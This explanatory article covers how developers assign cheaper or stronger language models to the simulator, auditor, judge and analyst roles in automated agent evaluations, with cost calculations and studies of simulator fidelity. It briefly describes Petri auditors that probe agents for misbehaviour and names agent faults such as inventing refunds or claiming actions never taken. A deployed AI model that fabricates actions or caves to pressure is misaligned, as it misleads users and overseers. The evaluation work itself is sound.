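# Using cheaper and stronger language models for different roles in automated evaluation

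## What language models do inside an automated evaluation

An automated evaluation is a test of an AI system that runs without real users. For early language models, the test was usually a prompt and a rule for scoring the response. Many current systems are agents, which hold long conversations, call software tools and change records in databases. A fixed list of questions covers little of this behavior, so developers use other language models for parts of the testing. One model plays the user, another grades the conversation, and a third may read hundreds of graded conversations and explain what went wrong.

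The *target* is the model or agent under test. The *simulator* is the model that plays the user, and sometimes the tools or the environment. An *auditor* is a simulator that probes for a particular kind of misbehaviour. The *judge*, which can be a language model or a simpler classifier, scores one conversation against stated criteria. The *analyst* reads many results together and describes the recurring failures and their causes. The *role assignment* is the choice of model and settings for each role.

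Evaluators often use a cheap model for the simulator and judge roles, which take thousands of calls, and a strong model for the analyst role, which takes a few. They need to know which roles a cheaper model can fill without changing the evaluation's conclusion, such as that a new version of an agent is fit for release or that most of its failures have the same cause.

### A refund request from start to finish

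A hypothetical online shop has a customer-service agent that may refund purchases of up to $100 within 30 days of delivery. The agent must first verify the customer's identity, and it must get explicit confirmation before it changes any record. The shop's developers write 200 scenarios and run the agent through each one five times, which produces 1,000 runs, or *rollouts*. In one scenario, the customer wants an $80 refund for headphones that arrived 41 days ago, and the correct outcome is a polite refusal.

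A simulator receives an instruction card and the conversation so far, and returns the next customer message, so it can react to what the agent says. Replayed messages from real customers can't. As *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) explains, a recorded "yes" or "that one" becomes incoherent as soon as the agent asks a different question. The simulator's instruction card can be detailed. In *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, Maiorano (2026) gives each simulated user a role, a level of knowledge, a goal, a style such as "skeptical" or "impatient", and a limit of two to eight turns before the user gives up.

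For the headphones, the card might tell the simulator to be annoyed and to reveal the delivery date only if the agent asks. *Simulator fidelity* can mean *contract fidelity*, which is following the card's instructions, or *realism*, which is behaving like a real customer. A simulated customer who gives the date in the first message fails at contract fidelity. One who writes flawless paragraphs and thanks the agent for its refusal may have followed the card exactly but lacks realism. If the average conversation has six customer messages, 1,000 rollouts take 6,000 simulator calls.

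The target receives only its own instructions, the customer's messages and the results of its tools. It writes replies and makes tool calls, such as looking up the order, checking the customer's identity or issuing the refund. It runs at least once per customer message and usually again after each tool result, so it runs more often than the simulator. Its model can't be swapped for a cheaper one, because that would make it a different target. The rollout produces a *transcript*, the full record of messages and tool calls.

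Some of the grading needs no language model. τ-Bench, a widely used benchmark with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, pairs an agent with a simulated customer. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a task succeeds if the final database matches the one correct end state and the agent's replies contain the required information, which a program checks by matching strings. The support example in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also involves a refund, and code checks that the ticket is resolved, the refund is processed, the agent called the identity and confirmation tools, the amount was at most $100, and the conversation took no more than ten turns. For the headphones, code should instead check that the database contains no refund.

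Such checks are cheap and repeatable, but an agent can pass them and still behave badly. It might refuse the refund and invent a reason, or promise a store credit that does not exist. The judge has to find these faults in the agent's wording. Its input is the transcript, the refund policy and the scoring criteria, often together with the results of the code checks. *GAUGE* (2026) reproduces a judge prompt for this kind of retail agent. The judge must assess policy adherence first (authenticate before acting, get explicit confirmation before any database write, fabricate nothing), then task resolution, efficiency and professionalism. Its answer ends in a score from 1 to 7, and a polite agent that skipped authentication must score low under the prompt's rules. Extracting the score can also fail. Before the evaluation had a parser that tolerated variations in formatting, 36.6% of the judge's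 scores came back empty.

In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), the judge fills in six ratings and a yes-or-no flag for actions that the agent claimed but never took. A fixed formula then turns these into pass or fail. To pass, a conversation must end in an appropriate outcome, score at least 4 out of 5 on both workflow adherence and guardrail compliance, and show no invented action and no hard failure in the code checks. A cheap judge can therefore confuse a 4 with a 5 on either scale without affecting the result, but confusing a 3 with a 4 can change it.

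If a single prompt covers all the criteria, the judge is called once per transcript, or 1,000 times here. Three separate graders for identity, policy and tone would require 3,000 calls. Microsoft's *Grader* documentation gives the general formula as scenarios times runs times graders per scenario.

Suppose 120 of the 1,000 conversations fail. The analyst receives those transcripts, or the judge's explanations of them, and looks for what they share. Perhaps 70 of the failures occur because the agent counts the 30 days from the wrong date, and another 30 because it gives in when the customer complains a second time. A judge call can't find these patterns because it covers only one conversation. The analyst produces a written report, often with a *failure taxonomy*, a list of named and defined failure types for labelling transcripts. Maiorano's taxonomy has ten categories. In the same case study,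 the agent answered correctly and then failed to act in 23% of the scenarios in which a user asked first for information and then for an action, which is the kind of pattern an analyst is meant to find. The analyst needs only a few long calls, or a few dozen if the transcripts are sent in batches.

Errors in this chain affect only the later steps. If the simulator gives away the delivery date unprompted, the agent isn't tested on the hard part of the scenario, the judge correctly passes the conversation, and the analyst gets no sign that anything was missing. A violation that the judge misses doesn't reach the analyst either. The analyst's own mistakes are easier to fix, because a person or another model can reread the transcripts. The common design therefore gives the cheap model the roles whose errors are hardest to detect afterwards, though this doesn't prove that a cheap model makes many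 such errors.

### Three ways to make a role cheaper

The obvious way to cut costs is to use a smaller model. In the part of Maiorano's pipeline that tests whether an agent keeps track of a conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash writes the user's follow-up questions and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scores the result. This is only half of the common design, because the judge is still the stronger model.

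Evaluators can also keep the same model and lower its *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much intermediate reasoning a model generates before it answers. They can combine this with using a different model. An example configuration in Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort as the auditor and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort as the judge. The auditor works on every turn of the conversation and the judge works once at the end, so extra reasoning by the judge adds less to the bill than extra reasoning by the auditor would.

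The third way is to use a classifier, which generates no text. A language model normally writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a full pass through the network. A classifier makes one pass and returns a probability for each permitted answer, say 0.93 for "violation" and 0.07 for "no violation". In *Our Own Jev*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier they built at PayPal to sort about 148,000 records of AI coding sessions. They froze the weights of an existing language model and trained a small adapter and an output head amounting to less than 1% of its size. The head classifies each session on three questions, including whether it is coding work. Judging 1,000 sessions costs about $0.06, compared with $6.30 for the large model it replaced.

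On 200 held-out sessions, the classifier agreed with the large model's labels 83–85% of the time on the coding question and 68–69.5% of the time on a choice among eight subject areas. Those figures measure how well it imitates one judge, which may itself be wrong. Both the classifier and the large model saw only a summary of each session, which a script made from the first 200 characters of the request and facts such as the number of tool calls, the file types and whether tests had run. A refund dispute is harder to summarize this way, because the summary would leave out the sentence in which the shop's agent invents a store credit.

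A classifier may also need retraining when the question changes. Weng and colleagues trained the head of one version only on two yes-or-no questions, and it scored 14% on the eight-way choice, where guessing gives 12.5%. *BERT-as-a-Judge* describes another small trained model that matches much larger judges at deciding whether an answer is correct. However, it compares each answer with a reference answer, and a refund conversation has no single reference because it can go well in many ways. A classifier of this type also writes no explanation, so the analyst has to go back to the transcripts to find out why a conversation failed.

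### How evaluation tools expose the choice

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains Inspect, an open-source framework on which several other evaluation tools run. UK AISI's *Using Models* explains how Inspect assigns models through *model roles*. A model role is a name in the evaluation code that stands for whichever model the person running the test assigns to it. The code refers to the "grader", Inspect's usual word for the judge, and a command-line option such as `--model-role grader=...` specifies the model. Each role can have its own reasoning effort and token limit. Developers can add other roles, so the refund test could have a "customer" as well as a "grader", and they could change the model in either role without editing the code. A role can also hold several models, in which case the built-in graders decide by majority vote.

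For the refund test, the developer has to switch on an option to include the full conversation in the built-in grader's prompt. By default, the prompt contains only the original input and the target's final answer, according to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, so even the best judge would miss a violation in the third message.

Petri, which runs on Inspect, has three predefined roles, all of them required: an auditor, a target and a judge. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 as a tool for finding worrying behaviour in language models, and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor starts from a short *seed instruction*, which for the shop might be to pose as a customer outside the refund window and get the money anyway. It then writes the target's system message, declares the tools, makes up their results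 and plays the customer, by default for up to 30 turns. If the target refuses, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a softer approach. The auditor remembers the first attempt, but the target has no record of it.

The judge then receives the whole transcript, including abandoned branches, with every message numbered. It scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of more than 35 default dimensions and cites messages as evidence. Some dimensions concern the audit itself, such as whether the auditor carried out a valid scenario. These matter a good deal when the auditor is a cheap model, because a clumsy audit that elicits nothing looks much like an audit of a well-behaved target. Meridian Labs recommends using the strongest available model as the judge, which contradicts the common design.

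Petri looks broadly for trouble, whereas Bloom measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, divide the work into four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads a description of the behaviour, with example transcripts if there are any, and writes a detailed account of what to measure.
2. **Ideation.** A model writes the scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt for the target.
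3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user and the tools in each scenario.
4. **Judgment.** A judge scores every transcript from 1 to 10, and a *meta-judge* reads the scores and summaries and reports on the whole set.

The meta-judge is in effect an analyst. Users of Bloom can choose a model for each stage, but Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1 as the evaluator at every stage of their own benchmark of 16 targets.

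Bloom now runs on Petri, which has changed its roles. In Meridian Labs' *Pipeline*, a single "scenarios" role covers both understanding and ideation, and Meridian Labs' *Evaluation* lists the auditor, target and judge roles that follow. The scenarios are plain text files that a person can edit before any rollout begins, so a bad scenario from a cheap model is fairly easy to catch if somebody reads the files.

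### When nobody chooses the grader

Inspect's built-in graders use the model named in the grading code or, if none is named, the model assigned to the "grader" role. If neither is set, they use the model under test. When a developer compares several targets without setting a grader, "each model grades its own samples", as UK AISI puts it. The evaluation runs without an error and every target receives a score. A developer who tries a cheaper target this way also unintentionally switches to a cheaper judge.

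One objection to this is that models may favour their own output, which is why Maiorano lists a separate grading model among the recommended practices. But the default can distort a comparison even if no model favours itself, because judges differ in their *true positive rate* (TPR), the share of real failures that they flag. Suppose agent A breaks the refund policy in 10% of its conversations and agent B in 8%. As judges, A's model catches 50% of A's violations and B's model catches 90% of B's, and neither raises false alarms. The evaluation then reports a violation rate of 5% for A and 7.2% for B, so B looks worse even though it breaks the policy less often.

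Developers can prevent this by assigning the role explicitly, or by passing `ModelRole("grader", required=True)` to the grader, which makes Inspect stop with an error if the role is empty. A weak shared judge can still rank the agents correctly. If A's weak model graded both agents and caught half of the violations in each, the reported rates would be 5% and 4%, which are far too low but in the correct order. That would be enough for a developer who only wants to know which agent to ship, but not for one who has promised to keep violations below 6%, because both agents would appear to meet the limit when neither does.

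## What each role costs

A weak judge may be good enough to rank two agents, but whether it is worth using also depends on how much it saves. Model providers charge by the token. They have one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher price, currently about five times as high, for the tokens it writes (output). For each role in the pipeline:

cost = calls × (input tokens per call × input price + output tokens per call × output price)

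The total bill is the combined cost of the simulator, the judge, the analyst and the target. A cheaper model lowers the prices of input and output tokens, but the number of calls and tokens depends mostly on how the developer designs the test.

### Why simulation is expensive

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the simulator has to reread its instructions and the whole conversation before it writes each message. Suppose its instructions are S tokens long, an average message is L tokens long, and the simulated customer speaks first and writes T messages in all. Before message number k, the conversation contains k − 1 customer messages and k − 1 replies, so the simulator reads S + 2(k − 1)L tokens. Over all T messages, that adds up to

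T·S + T(T − 1)·L

The first term grows in proportion to the number of messages, and the second grows roughly with its square. For the online shop's refund test, suppose the instructions, including general rules for playing a customer, take 3,600 tokens and the average message takes 100. The simulator then reads 24,600 tokens per conversation with six customer messages, 45,000 with ten, and 195,000 with 30, which is Petri's default limit. If the customer's messages average 50 tokens, ten of them come to only 500 tokens of output.

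Those assumptions are close to the measurements in *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), which ran seven simulators on 375 customer-service tasks from the τ-Bench family. The simulators read between 26,050 and 57,888 tokens per conversation on average. One of them, Gemma-31B, read 43,696 tokens and wrote 461.

The judge reads a finished transcript. If it makes c calls, each with J tokens of policy and criteria, it reads about c(J + 2TL) tokens in total, which grows only linearly with the length of the conversation. The simulator therefore tends to be the more expensive role when conversations are long, and the judge tends to be when many criteria are graded separately.

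### A budget for 1,000 conversations

This example uses 1,000 conversations with ten customer messages each. In each conversation, the simulator reads 45,000 tokens and writes 500. The judge makes five calls per conversation, one for each criterion. In each call, it reads 8,000 tokens (the transcript with its tool results, the refund policy and the criterion) and writes 300. The analyst makes a single call, in which it reads 260,000 tokens and writes a 5,000-token report. Its input consists of its instructions and roughly 2,000 tokens for each of the 120 failed conversations.

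The strong model costs 80 times as much per token as the cheap one at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Its *Flagship models* page listed GPT-6.2 Astra, a strong model, at $8 and $40 in late November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 costs the same as Luna for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*), and its Claude Fable 5.2 costs the same as Astra (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*).

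The simulator reads 45 million tokens in total and writes half a million. That costs $4.75 on Luna ($4.50 for input and $0.25 for output) and $380 on Astra ($360 for input and $20 for output). The judge reads 40 million tokens and writes 1.5 million, which costs the same overall on each model.

| Role assignment | Simulator | Judge | Analyst | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cheap | $4.75 | $4.75 | $0.03 | $9.53 |
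| Split: only the analyst is strong | $4.75 | $4.75 | $2.28 | $11.78 |
| Strong judge and analyst | $4.75 | $380.00 | $2.28 | $387.03 |
| All strong | $380.00 | $380.00 | $2.28 | $762.28 |

A strong analyst adds $2.25 to the all-cheap bill, while a strong judge or a strong simulator adds about $375. The analyst would have to make 167 calls of this size before it cost as much as the strong judge, so a developer has little reason to use a cheaper one. It is harder to decide whether a better judge or simulator is worth $375. It may well be for a single test before a major release, but a team that runs the evaluation 20 times a month would pay about $15,200 for the all-strong assignment and $236 for the split one.

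A slightly longer prompt can sharply raise the cost of an analyst call. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, a prompt of more than 272,000 tokens doubles that model's input price and raises its output price by half for the entire request. The example's analyst call would cost $2.85 on that model, but one with 280,000 input tokens would cost about $6. Splitting the work into two smaller calls would avoid the surcharge, but neither call would include all the failures.

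Any such budget goes out of date quickly. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the price changes since June 2026, when OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 and $6 per million tokens. At those prices, the cheap simulator and judge in the example would have cost $97 together. OpenAI's 80% price cut on July 30 would have lowered that to $19.40, and with GPT-6 Luna the total is $9.50. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic released lower-cost models within hours of each other (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*).

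Prices at the top have fallen much less. The most expensive model in OpenAI's June release, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost five times as much as the cheapest, while Astra now costs 80 times as much as Luna. The gap grew partly because Astra is a new, more expensive tier. Still, a developer who decided in June that splitting the roles saved too little has reason to recalculate.

List prices are also only a rough guide to what a job costs. *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, 2026) compares prices per token, but *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the average saving at around 75%. One reason may be the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. When Willison put the same long prompt through both models' tokenizers, the new one produced about 1.25 times as many tokens, which alone would reduce a 90% saving to about 87.5%. To compare models from different companies,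 a developer should run a few dozen conversations on each and compare the bills.

### Caching and batch discounts

The table uses the full price for every token, but *prompt caching* lowers the price of repeated text. The provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges a fraction of the input price for it when later calls begin with the same text. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store text for 30 minutes and $0.40 per million to read it back, compared with the normal input price of $8 per million.

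Caching helps the simulator a great deal, because each of its prompts consists of the previous prompt plus two new messages. Of the 45,000 tokens it reads per conversation, only 5,400 are new (the 3,600 tokens of instructions and the 18 messages before its last one), and the other 39,600 are repeats. For 1,000 conversations on Astra, storing the new text costs $54, reading the repeats costs about $16, and the output still costs $20, so the strong simulator's total cost falls from $380 to $90.

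For the judge, the saving from caching depends on the order of the prompt. If the transcript and policy come first and the criterion last, the five calls for a conversation share most of their text. If they share 7,500 of their 8,000 tokens, the strong judge costs $167 instead of $380, provided that the first call has stored the shared text before the other four begin. If the criterion comes first, the cache is useless because the prompts differ from the start.

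The developer could instead put all five criteria into one call. That call would use 10,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, for a total of $140 without caching. This is only $27 less than five separate calls with caching, so cost is a weak reason to merge a handful of criteria. Cost matters more with a list as long as Petri's.

Providers also give discounts to customers who can wait. Anthropic's *Pricing* documentation lists a 50% discount for *batch processing*, in which the customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. This discount can be combined with Anthropic's caching discount. OpenAI's batch discount is also 50%. The judge and the analyst are well suited to batch processing because they start work after the conversations have ended.

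The simulator doesn't suit batch processing, because it can't write its second message until the target has answered the first. Anthropic gives a similar reason for offering no batch discount on its hosted agent sessions, saying they are "stateful and interactive". A developer could batch the simulator's requests by advancing all 1,000 conversations one message at a time, but the waits would add up. For several models, including Astra and Luna, OpenAI takes 30% off requests if it can take up to two hours to complete them. At two hours per round, ten rounds of simulator messages could take 20 hours, not counting the target's replies.

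Caching for the simulator and judge, and batch processing for the judge and analyst, reduce the cost of the all-strong assignment from $762 to about $174. These discounts can't make the evaluation less accurate because each role keeps the same model and reads the same text. A developer who finds the strong models too expensive should use the discounts before switching to weaker models. The split assignment would still cost much less, at a few dollars.

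### Reasoning, retries and the target

Reasoning adds to the bill because providers charge for it as output, even though it never appears in the conversation. In Jain and Sandhu's measurements, Gemma-31B wrote 461 tokens per conversation with reasoning switched off, while Qwen3.6-35B, a model of similar size, wrote 7,524 with reasoning switched on. If the strong simulator in the example wrote 7,500 tokens per conversation instead of 500, its output would cost $300 instead of $20. Caching would not reduce this cost, because it discounts only input. Reasoning would make up about three-quarters of the cached simulator's bill.

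The effort setting can affect cost almost as much as the choice of model. Willison asked Claude Haiku 5.5 for the same drawing at several effort levels and paid 0.09 cents at the lowest and 3.4 cents at the highest, a 36-fold difference. His request was only 27 tokens long, so nearly all of the cost was output. The difference would be much smaller for a judge that reads 8,000 tokens. Users can't switch off reasoning in Haiku 5.5, and its default effort is medium, so a developer who uses it as the simulator at the default setting pays for reasoning even on short replies such as "yes, that's my order number".

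Retries add calls. If a share f of all calls fails, including retries, the average number of attempts per usable answer is 1/(1 − f). *GAUGE* initially lost 36.6% of its scores, and at that rate, repeating the calls instead of fixing the parser would have raised the judge's cost by 58%. A failure in the simulator can be more expensive. If it breaks character in its eighth message and the developer discards the conversation, the target's replies are lost too. Such failures are separate from technical faults, which can be rare. Only two of the 2,625 runs in Jain and Sandhu's experiment stopped because of an infrastructure error.

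The table omits the target's cost because no role assignment can reduce it. Suppose the shop's agent runs on GPT-6.2 Sol, a mid-priced model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. It makes 15 calls per conversation, including those after tool results, and each call reads 8,000 tokens and writes 150. The target then costs $262.50 for 1,000 conversations at full price. Including the target, the split assignment costs $274 and the all-strong one $1,025, which is less than four times as much, compared with 65 times as much when the target is excluded. If the agent ran on Astra, it would cost $1,050, and the split assignment would save about 41% of the total bill.

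### What CompanionBench spent

Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) reported the cost of running *CompanionBench*, a benchmark for AI companions that offer emotional support. They ran 28 agents against 500 simulated users in Chinese and again in English, for 14,000 conversations per language, each 20 turns long. Generating the conversations cost $736 for Chinese and $675 for English, or about five cents per conversation. They call this the only expensive stage and say judging costs "comparatively little".

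The $736 for rollouts covers the target's replies as well as the simulator's messages, so it doesn't show that simulation is the expensive role. The 28 targets ranged from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, while the simulator was a single model that Liu and colleagues had trained on messages from real users. A cheaper simulator would have saved an unknown, perhaps small, part of the $736.

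Judging was cheap for reasons that don't apply to every evaluation. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made only two passes over each transcript, while the simulator and the target processed the conversation again at every turn. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1 also served as judges, but together they produced only about 11,000 scores per language, compared with DeepSeek's 14,000. Judging would have cost much more if each of those two models had graded all ten of the benchmark's capabilities in separate calls on every transcript.

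Liu and colleagues kept one set of transcripts per language and used it for every later analysis, so they could add the two extra judges after the main experiment without paying for new rollouts. The shop's developers could likewise grade the saved conversations with Luna, then pay for Astra to grade some or all of them again. If they change the simulator, however, they have to run the target again, because the conversations will be different.

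Running fewer conversations also saves money, including on the target. When Liu and colleagues repeatedly drew 200 of the simulated users at random, the English ranking of the 28 agents stayed almost the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.987 with the full result. Using 200 users per language would have cut the total cost of the rollouts from $1,411 to about $565. But 200 users were too few for some of the detailed results. One capability, challenging a user's distorted view of themselves, came up in only about a fifth of a typical agent's conversations, and its scores stabilized only with at least 300 users.

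### Speed and rate limits

A cheap evaluation can still be too slow to use. Each message in a conversation has to wait for the previous one, so the response times add up. Suppose the simulator takes three seconds per message and the target takes 15 seconds to call its tools and reply. Ten rounds last three minutes. If the developer runs 20 conversations at a time, 1,000 of them take two and a half hours. A simulator that answered instantly would save only 25 minutes, because the target takes up most of the time.

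Running more conversations at once can shorten an evaluation, but providers limit how many requests or tokens a customer can send in a given period. In the example, the simulator reads 300,000 tokens a minute and the target reads 800,000. If the provider allowed the simulator's model only 150,000 tokens a minute, the run would take at least five hours, however low the price. Meridian Labs warns that these limits, rather than the user's own computers, usually determine how many Petri audits can run in parallel. Setting the number of connections too high slows the run further, because the provider rejects requests and the software has to retry them. Anthropic has three standard tiers of limits, so a new customer may have to wait longer than an established one for the same evaluation.

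Developers can pay for speed. Anthropic charges double for a fast mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in Ultrafast mode, and will charge six times from March 2027. Speeding up the simulator saves little time while the target is slower. A fast mode is rarely worth paying for with the judge, because its 5,000 calls don't depend on one another and can run in parallel up to the rate limit.

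A cheaper model is often faster, and Anthropic describes Haiku 5.5 as its fastest so far, but high reasoning effort can cancel that advantage. Willison's drawing took seven seconds at low effort and more than five minutes at maximum. A five-minute wait matters little for an analyst that writes one report, but a simulator that took that long over each of ten messages would make a single refund conversation last more than 50 minutes.

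## Simulating users with a cheaper model

A cheap simulator saves money only if the target still faces the test that the developer designed. In the refund scenario, revealing the delivery date too early is only one way to spoil that test. The simulator could also invent a delivery date of last week, which would make a refund the correct answer instead of a refusal. If it ends the conversation after the agent's first question, the database contains no refund, so the code check passes even though the agent never had to refuse anything. And if it thanks the agent for refusing, the test doesn't show whether the agent would give in to a second complaint.

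A simulated user that leaves early can inflate the agent's score when the correct outcome is to do nothing. When the correct outcome is an action, such as an exchange, the same error makes the agent fail a task it could have completed. A developer therefore can't correct for simulator errors by adjusting scores by a fixed amount.

Simulator errors can be common. For *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-Bench, two annotators reviewed each conversation and found simulator errors in 40% of retail, 47% of airline and 16% of telecom conversations. Most were harmless, but 12%, 13% and 6% of conversations, respectively, had errors that made the task impossible. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later benchmark in the same family, annotators found errors that severe in only 4 of 194 conversations.

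A better simulation method can also reduce errors without a more expensive model. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), a simulator based on Qwen3-235B failed on 137 of 500 workflows. Half of its errors were "goal drift", meaning it skipped a step, switched to a fallback too early or did things in the wrong order. The paper's method, ReUST, reduced the failures to 34 with the same model.

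### Seven simulators and one agent

Jain and Sandhu built UserProxyBench to measure contract fidelity separately from the agent's success. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the simulator, running each of seven simulators once on all 375 tasks in telecom, retail, banking and airline support. Every simulator received the task's private instruction card and the same general rules, including one to wait for the agent to ask before giving information.

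Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight pass-or-fail criteria for each task, based on the card and the rules, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked them. Opus then graded the conversations without knowing which simulator had played the customer. The User Fidelity Score (UFS) is the share of conversations in which the simulator meets every criterion that applies:

UFS = (1/N) × Σᵢ Πⱼ 1{criterion j passes in conversation i}

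N is the number of conversations, and 1{…} equals 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so a single failure makes the product for that conversation zero. Tasks have 5.7 criteria on average, so a simulator that met each one 97% of the time, independently of the others, would score only about 84%.

The table shows results averaged over the four domains. The agent's reward is the share of tasks it completed correctly, and costs are based on August 2026 prices.

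| Simulator | Cost per conversation | UFS | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.184 | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.056 | 86.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | $0.025 | 61.2% | 77.9% |
| Gemma-31B | $0.018 | 84.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-26B | $0.015 | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.014 | 59.9% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.006 | 75.2% | 72.0% |

The same agent's reward ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. In retail alone, it ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%. A developer who switched the user simulator from Gemini 3.5 Flash to GPT-5.4 mini would save about four cents per conversation but might conclude that the agent had become much worse.

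A model's price is a poor guide to how faithfully it simulates users. Gemma-31B, an open-weight model, scored 6.7 points higher overall than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about a tenth of the cost. Its lead comes entirely from telecom, where it scored 78.1% and Sonnet scored 47.4%. Across the other three domains, Sonnet averaged 87.9% and Gemma 86.7%. The shop would have little reason to pay ten times as much for Sonnet's 1.2-point advantage there, but it shouldn't expect Gemma to simulate a customer better than Sonnet in a refund test.

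Sonnet ran without extended reasoning because the test software didn't pass on the setting. Reasoning might not have helped, though, since GPT-5.4 mini at high effort and Qwen3.6-35B with reasoning on had the two lowest scores.

Most simulator errors are hard to detect from the agent's reward. Among the successful conversations, 24.4% contained at least one violation by the simulator. The most common kind, with 480 failures, was premature disclosure. In one telecom conversation, for example, Qwen3.6-35B opened with a name and phone number that the agent hadn't requested. Premature disclosure lowered the agent's success rate by only 4.3 points on average, and in the median comparison the rate was 3.3 points higher. Goal deviation, such as stopping early or accepting an outcome that the card forbids, occurred only 134 times but lowered the success rate by 51.5 points. *ARGUS* (2026) similarly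 reports that weaker simulators made more errors, but many of the flawed conversations still counted as successes.

Premature disclosure still changes what the evaluation measures. In successful conversations with simulators that disclosed too much, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average. A success with such a simulator is therefore weak evidence that the shop's agent checks delivery dates.

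The overall score can also hide which errors a simulator makes. When Jain and Sandhu removed the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth place to third and Gemma-26B fell from fourth to last. Gemma-26B tended to invent things. In one conversation, it told the agent it was turning off airplane mode but made no tool call, and the phone stayed in airplane mode.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because each simulator played each task only once. By a rough calculation, sampling error alone gives Gemma-31B's fidelity score a margin of about four points either way, which is twice the gap between its score and Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Opus also wrote the criteria and applied them, so if it misread an instruction card, the same mistake could affect both steps. One of the two researchers checked ten tasks from start to finish, plus 50 other criteria and judgments, but nobody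 repeated the check independently.

Other experiments found smaller effects from changing the simulator. *Lost in Simulation* kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-Bench's retail tasks and varied the simulator. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a GPT-5.5 agent completed 39.2% to 44.5% of tasks, depending on which of three OpenAI models simulated the user. A manual review of 312 answers from the GPT-5.5 user found only 4 that were incorrect. Neither experiment included a small, cheap simulator, so they don't show that one would be equally safe.

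### Following instructions and resembling people

UserProxyBench doesn't measure how realistic simulated users are. Real customers forget order numbers, answer half a question and lose patience, and some volunteer everything at once. Contract fidelity matters most when a developer wants to repeat the same test on two versions of an agent. A developer who wants to predict how the agent will do with the public also needs realistic simulated users.

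*Lost in Simulation* tested realism by replacing the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They worked through 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, with GPT-4o as the agent. A task's difficulty level was the agent's success rate over five simulated runs, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%.

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of its conversations with American participants, compared with 50% in simulation. That small gap hides larger ones that partly cancel out. On the tasks that it had never completed in simulation, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On the tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. The paper combines these gaps in an expected calibration error (ECE):

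ECE = Σᵢ wᵢ × |success rate with peopleᵢ − success rate in simulationᵢ|

Here wᵢ is the share of human conversations at difficulty level i. For the American participants, the error was 15.1 points. Some of that error may come from the method, because five failures don't prove a task is impossible. A second set of runs with the same simulator would probably also have produced a few successes at the lowest level.

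The simulator represented some groups better than others. Its calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with the first group and 39.4% with the second, so no single simulated success rate could have matched both.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made a broader comparison. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-Bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. Their User-Sim Index (USI) is the average of six scores out of 100:

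USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + 100 × (1 − ECE)) / 6

D1 to D4 compare how simulated and real customers write, share information, seek clarification and react to errors. Eval compares how the two groups of customers rate the agent, and ECE is again the gap in success rates, but as a fraction. Each behavior in D1 to D4 gets a similarity score of 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H), where M is its frequency in the simulator and H is its frequency in people. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48.

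Groups of people scored 92.7 on the index when Zhou and colleagues compared them with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models did not reliably score higher, except within OpenAI's GPT series. The small Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than Claude Opus 4 (69.5 versus 59.2), and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher than the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro (74.7 versus 61.7).

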